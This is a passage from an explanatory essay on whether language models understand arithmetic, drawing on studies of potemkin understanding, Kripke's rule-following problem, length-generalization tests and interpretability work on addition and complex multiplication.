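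They are more cautious about large language models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from recited text to general procedures, that work in parallel with little central control. In logic experiments they cite, one circuit correctly processed the form of an argument, but other circuits that responded to its content often overrode it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument if it had an implausible premise, such as "All vegetations are institutions." So even if researchers found a sound circuit for complex multiplication, they would need to know how often it determines the answer before trusting the model's results.

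### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Examiners also have to judge people's understanding from a few questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this usually works. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and calls the correct interpretation f*. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, so a good exam uses a set of questions, called a keystone, that nobody with one of these misunderstandings would answer entirely correctly. If a person's f agrees with f* on the keystone, it agrees on every relevant example.

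This inference fails for a language model if the model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't. It might then pass the exam and still have the wrong f, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as the usual sign that a person understands a concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognise, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when producing or editing examples. When answering yes/no questions about whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, which is 0.55 times the error rate of guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme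 correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Mancoridis and colleagues also use examples, rather than a test of people on the same tasks, to argue that someone who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. Students who can recite a definition do sometimes misapply it. But regardless of the rates, a correct exam answer shows understanding only if other explanations for it are unlikely, and those explanations may differ between a model and a person.

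A model might correctly define the argument of a complex number as its angle from the positive horizontal axis, then give the argument of −1−i as 45° because the ratio of the imaginary part to the real part is 1. The right answer is −135°. A student who made this mistake has probably learned a formula without thinking about the plane. Most teachers would expect a student who answered correctly to find the argument of −2−2i as well, but it would be safer to check whether a model can.

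### Which rule does a calculator follow?

Any set of questions is finite, while a rule such as addition covers infinitely many cases. The philosopher Saul Kripke built a sceptical problem on this, drawing on Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57 and now works out 68+57. The obvious answer is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant *quus*, where

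$$x\ \text{quus}\ y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every sum the person has ever done fits both rules, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 correct and 5 incorrect. Complex multiplication has similar alternatives, such as an operation that follows the usual rule when the real and imaginary parts of both numbers are below 100 and gives 0 otherwise.

Inspecting all of a neural network's weights does not solve this problem. The weights determine how the network responds to any input it can take, including the inputs it gets wrong. GPT-J's wrong answers, for example, are often off by 10. One could describe GPT-J as adding with errors, or as perfectly computing some other function that differs from addition in those places. The weights are the same under both descriptions, so one needs a standard from outside the network to call an answer a mistake.

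The labels on the inputs and outputs come from outside the network too. If someone used discrete logarithms to rename the tokens of a network that adds modulo 112, the same weights would multiply modulo 113, so the weights alone don't determine which description is right.

According to *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026), Kripke's own answer is that following a rule depends on public practice and shared standards of correction, not on a private mental fact. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also appeals to the social function of language, and treats rules as models of regularities in behaviour rather than its source. On such views, people mean addition by "plus" partly because others would correct them if they said that 68 + 57 is 5.

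In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) contrast speakers, who take part in a continuing practice of correction, with models on a benchmark, whose answers are compared with a fixed list of past judgements. The contrast is less sharp outside benchmarks, because people judge models' answers both in training and in use. Beckmann and Queloz note that, on one view of concepts, it is enough that others can judge whether a system applies them correctly.

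### Turning the problem into a test

Barman and colleagues conclude that high scores on familiar problems are weak evidence that a model has learned a rule. They propose testing whether a model can state the rule in general terms and keep applying it as the problems grow. They ran these tests on ten open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, and switched off the "thinking" mode of the Qwen3 models.

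One test used 214 pairs of word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write the formula (a−b−c)d, then use its own formula to solve the second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 53 and 89 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is $3,485. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the second problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas.

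With numbers of up to 13 digits, these two scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula over 85% of the time. Much of this decline must be ordinary difficulty with long numbers, although Barman and colleagues interpret it as a failure to apply rules. In a control, Qwen3-32B tried to solve the large-number problems directly with the same list of quantities and scored 45.3%, hardly better than with the formula.

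In another test, the prompt contained a complete rule for adding two numbers one column at a time, and the model had to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Barman and colleagues distinguish a gradual decline, which could come from limits such as memory, from a sudden collapse, which they take as a sign that the model has not learned the rule. Qwen3-32B's decline looks gradual. With a constant error rate per digit, its accuracy would fall from 90% at five digits to about 48% at 35, somewhat above the actual 39%. Llama-3.1-70B fell much faster, from 82% to 0%, when a constant error rate would have left it at about 25%.

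Barman and colleagues also trained a version of Llama with one billion parameters to add numbers with up to 15 digits. It got 94.4% of such sums right, but only 0.1% when the numbers had one or two more digits. They then trained another copy with added Fourier features and extra training signals about digits and carries. In tests on numbers below 1,000, a probe could read the last digit of the sum with 84.8% accuracy, up from 12.7%. Accuracy on sums with one or two extra digits rose to 26.7%, but with three or four extra digits it was still 0.1%. A model can therefore represent digits well on circles and still lack a procedure that extends to longer numbers.

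Position embeddings that mark which digits belong in the same column helped more. A model trained on numbers with up to 20 digits solved none of the sums with three or four extra digits without these embeddings, and 34.2% with them. So some of the original failure came from not lining up the digits, which is separate from knowing how to add them.

These tests can show that a model does not apply a rule reliably. They can't refute Kripke's sceptic, because even a longer test is finite. A model that added 35-digit numbers perfectly might do something else at 36 digits, and so might a person. But knowing the mechanism can help us judge whether we have enough evidence to rely on a rule in practice. If a circuit treats every column the same way, we have some reason to expect it to work on the next column too.

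### From using rotations to understanding rotation

Finding that a language model multiplies complex numbers by composing rotations would not be enough to show that it understands rotation. On Nanda and colleagues' account, the addition network multiplies roots of unity, although it was never trained on complex numbers, angles or shapes. Even an ordinary clock can be used to add by rotation, since turning the hour hand 180° from 8 brings it to 2, but nobody thinks the clock understands what rotation is.

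Unlike the clock, the network found its procedure through training. That may justify saying that it has learned addition modulo 113, as Beckmann and Queloz claim, but not that it has learned about rotation. They report a criterion from recent philosophy under which an internal feature represents something only if the system uses the feature in a way that explains its success at tasks about that thing. The network succeeds at tasks about remainders, so by this criterion its circles represent remainders, and rotation describes how the network combines them.

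The same distinction applies to language models, whose rotary position embeddings rotate vectors even in text that has nothing to do with geometry. A circuit that multiplied complex numbers in polar form would be more interesting, because its angles would represent the arguments of numbers in the prompt. But a model could have such a circuit and still be unable to say where the point 3+2i ends up after a quarter turn.

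### From rules of thumb to a lack of understanding

The finding that models add with many narrow rules does not by itself show that they don't understand addition. An engineer may remember that (1+i)² is 2i and also know that squaring doubles the angle from 45° to 90° and squares the modulus, from √2 to 2. Someone else may have memorised the same answer for an exam and know nothing more. Both answer from memory, so their method alone doesn't show which of them understands.

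Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely heavily on shortcuts, but argue that people can also override a shortcut and look for a few principles that explain many cases. They find only scattered signs of such control in language models. The engineer, unlike the other person, can override the shortcut if someone questions the answer 2i. Rules of thumb therefore count against understanding only if a person or model has nothing else to fall back on. Finding such rules does not show that nothing else is there.

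A collection of narrow rules can be exact. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit, which would always give the right answer if the estimate were always close enough. Together, the neurons would then carry out a correct procedure for addition, even though each one would still look like a rule of thumb.

The rectangular rule is a sensible way to compute (3+2i)(1−4i), even for someone who also understands the rotation method. A circuit that uses this rule is therefore not evidence that the model has missed something, though people may be inclined to see rotation as insight and the rule's four products as mechanical work.

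### What a model's own explanation adds

A model's explanation of its arithmetic may not show how it reached the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation described carrying the 1, but its internal features showed a different method. Barman and colleagues found a mismatch even when a model wrote out its steps before answering. When asked to add 55,900 and 40,560 by the column rule, Qwen3-32B wrote a 0 for every digit of the sum, and its last recorded step would have given 100,000. It then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its written steps.

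The written steps may still have helped. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 39% of sums right with the column rule, 26% when it answered directly and 14% when it wrote out its working in its own way. Perhaps the column rule did better because its steps repeat the remaining digits of both numbers, which the model copied almost perfectly. Written steps can therefore improve an answer without correctly describing how the model reached it.

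An explanation can also be evidence of a model's knowledge of the subject, whether or not it describes how the model calculates. Someone who learned to multiply complex numbers years ago may do it automatically and still be able to explain why the moduli multiply. A model could repeat a good explanation from a textbook, so the useful test is whether it can apply the explanation. If the explanation includes the rule that multiplying by the conjugate of w reverses the rotation produced by w, the model should be able to predict that z times the conjugate of w is real whenever z and w lie on the same line through zero. Mancoridis and colleagues' results are a reason to ask such follow-up questions instead of accepting the explanation.

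### Moving between the two forms

A person who understands complex numbers can use their geometry to check the algebra without repeating the calculation. The modulus of (3+2i)(1−4i) must be √221. If someone loses the sign of i² and gets −5−10i, the squares of the parts add up to 125 instead of 221. The incorrect answer 11+10i has the right modulus, since 121+100 is 221, but its angle is 42.3° instead of −42.3°.

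The connection also works in the other direction, where multiplication helps solve a geometry problem. Suppose that two neighbouring corners of a square are at 1+2i and 4+3i, and that the other two lie to the left as one walks from the first to the second. The side between them is 3+i, and multiplying it by i rotates it a quarter turn to the left, which gives −1+3i. Adding this to each corner gives the other two corners, 5i and 3+6i. The problem doesn't mention multiplication, so the solver has to recognise that multiplying by i will help.

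If understanding is a grasp of connections, success at tasks like these would be better evidence of it than finding either circuit alone. A rectangular circuit can produce perfect answers without representing any angle, and a polar circuit can add angles without any link to problems about squares. The ability to choose the convenient form for each problem also matters, for example by using the four products for (3+2i)(1−4i) and angles for (1+i)²⁰, which is −1,024.

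A model could pass such tests by learning a recipe for each type of problem, since textbooks contain many problems about squares in the complex plane. The tests would therefore need unfamiliar problems, and questions where the usual recipe gives a wrong answer. Searle could still object that the clerk in his Chinese room might do all of this with a longer book of instructions, so success would not settle whether the symbols mean anything to the model.

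Studying mechanisms could strengthen this evidence. Suppose a model solved both kinds of problem, and researchers found directions in its activations that encoded the argument of 3+2i while it computed a product. They could change the angle along those directions while the model answered a question about where the point lies. If the answer changed to match, the model would be using one representation for the algebra and the geometry. If it did not, the model might have learned two separate skills and a way to translate between them, as many students do at first.
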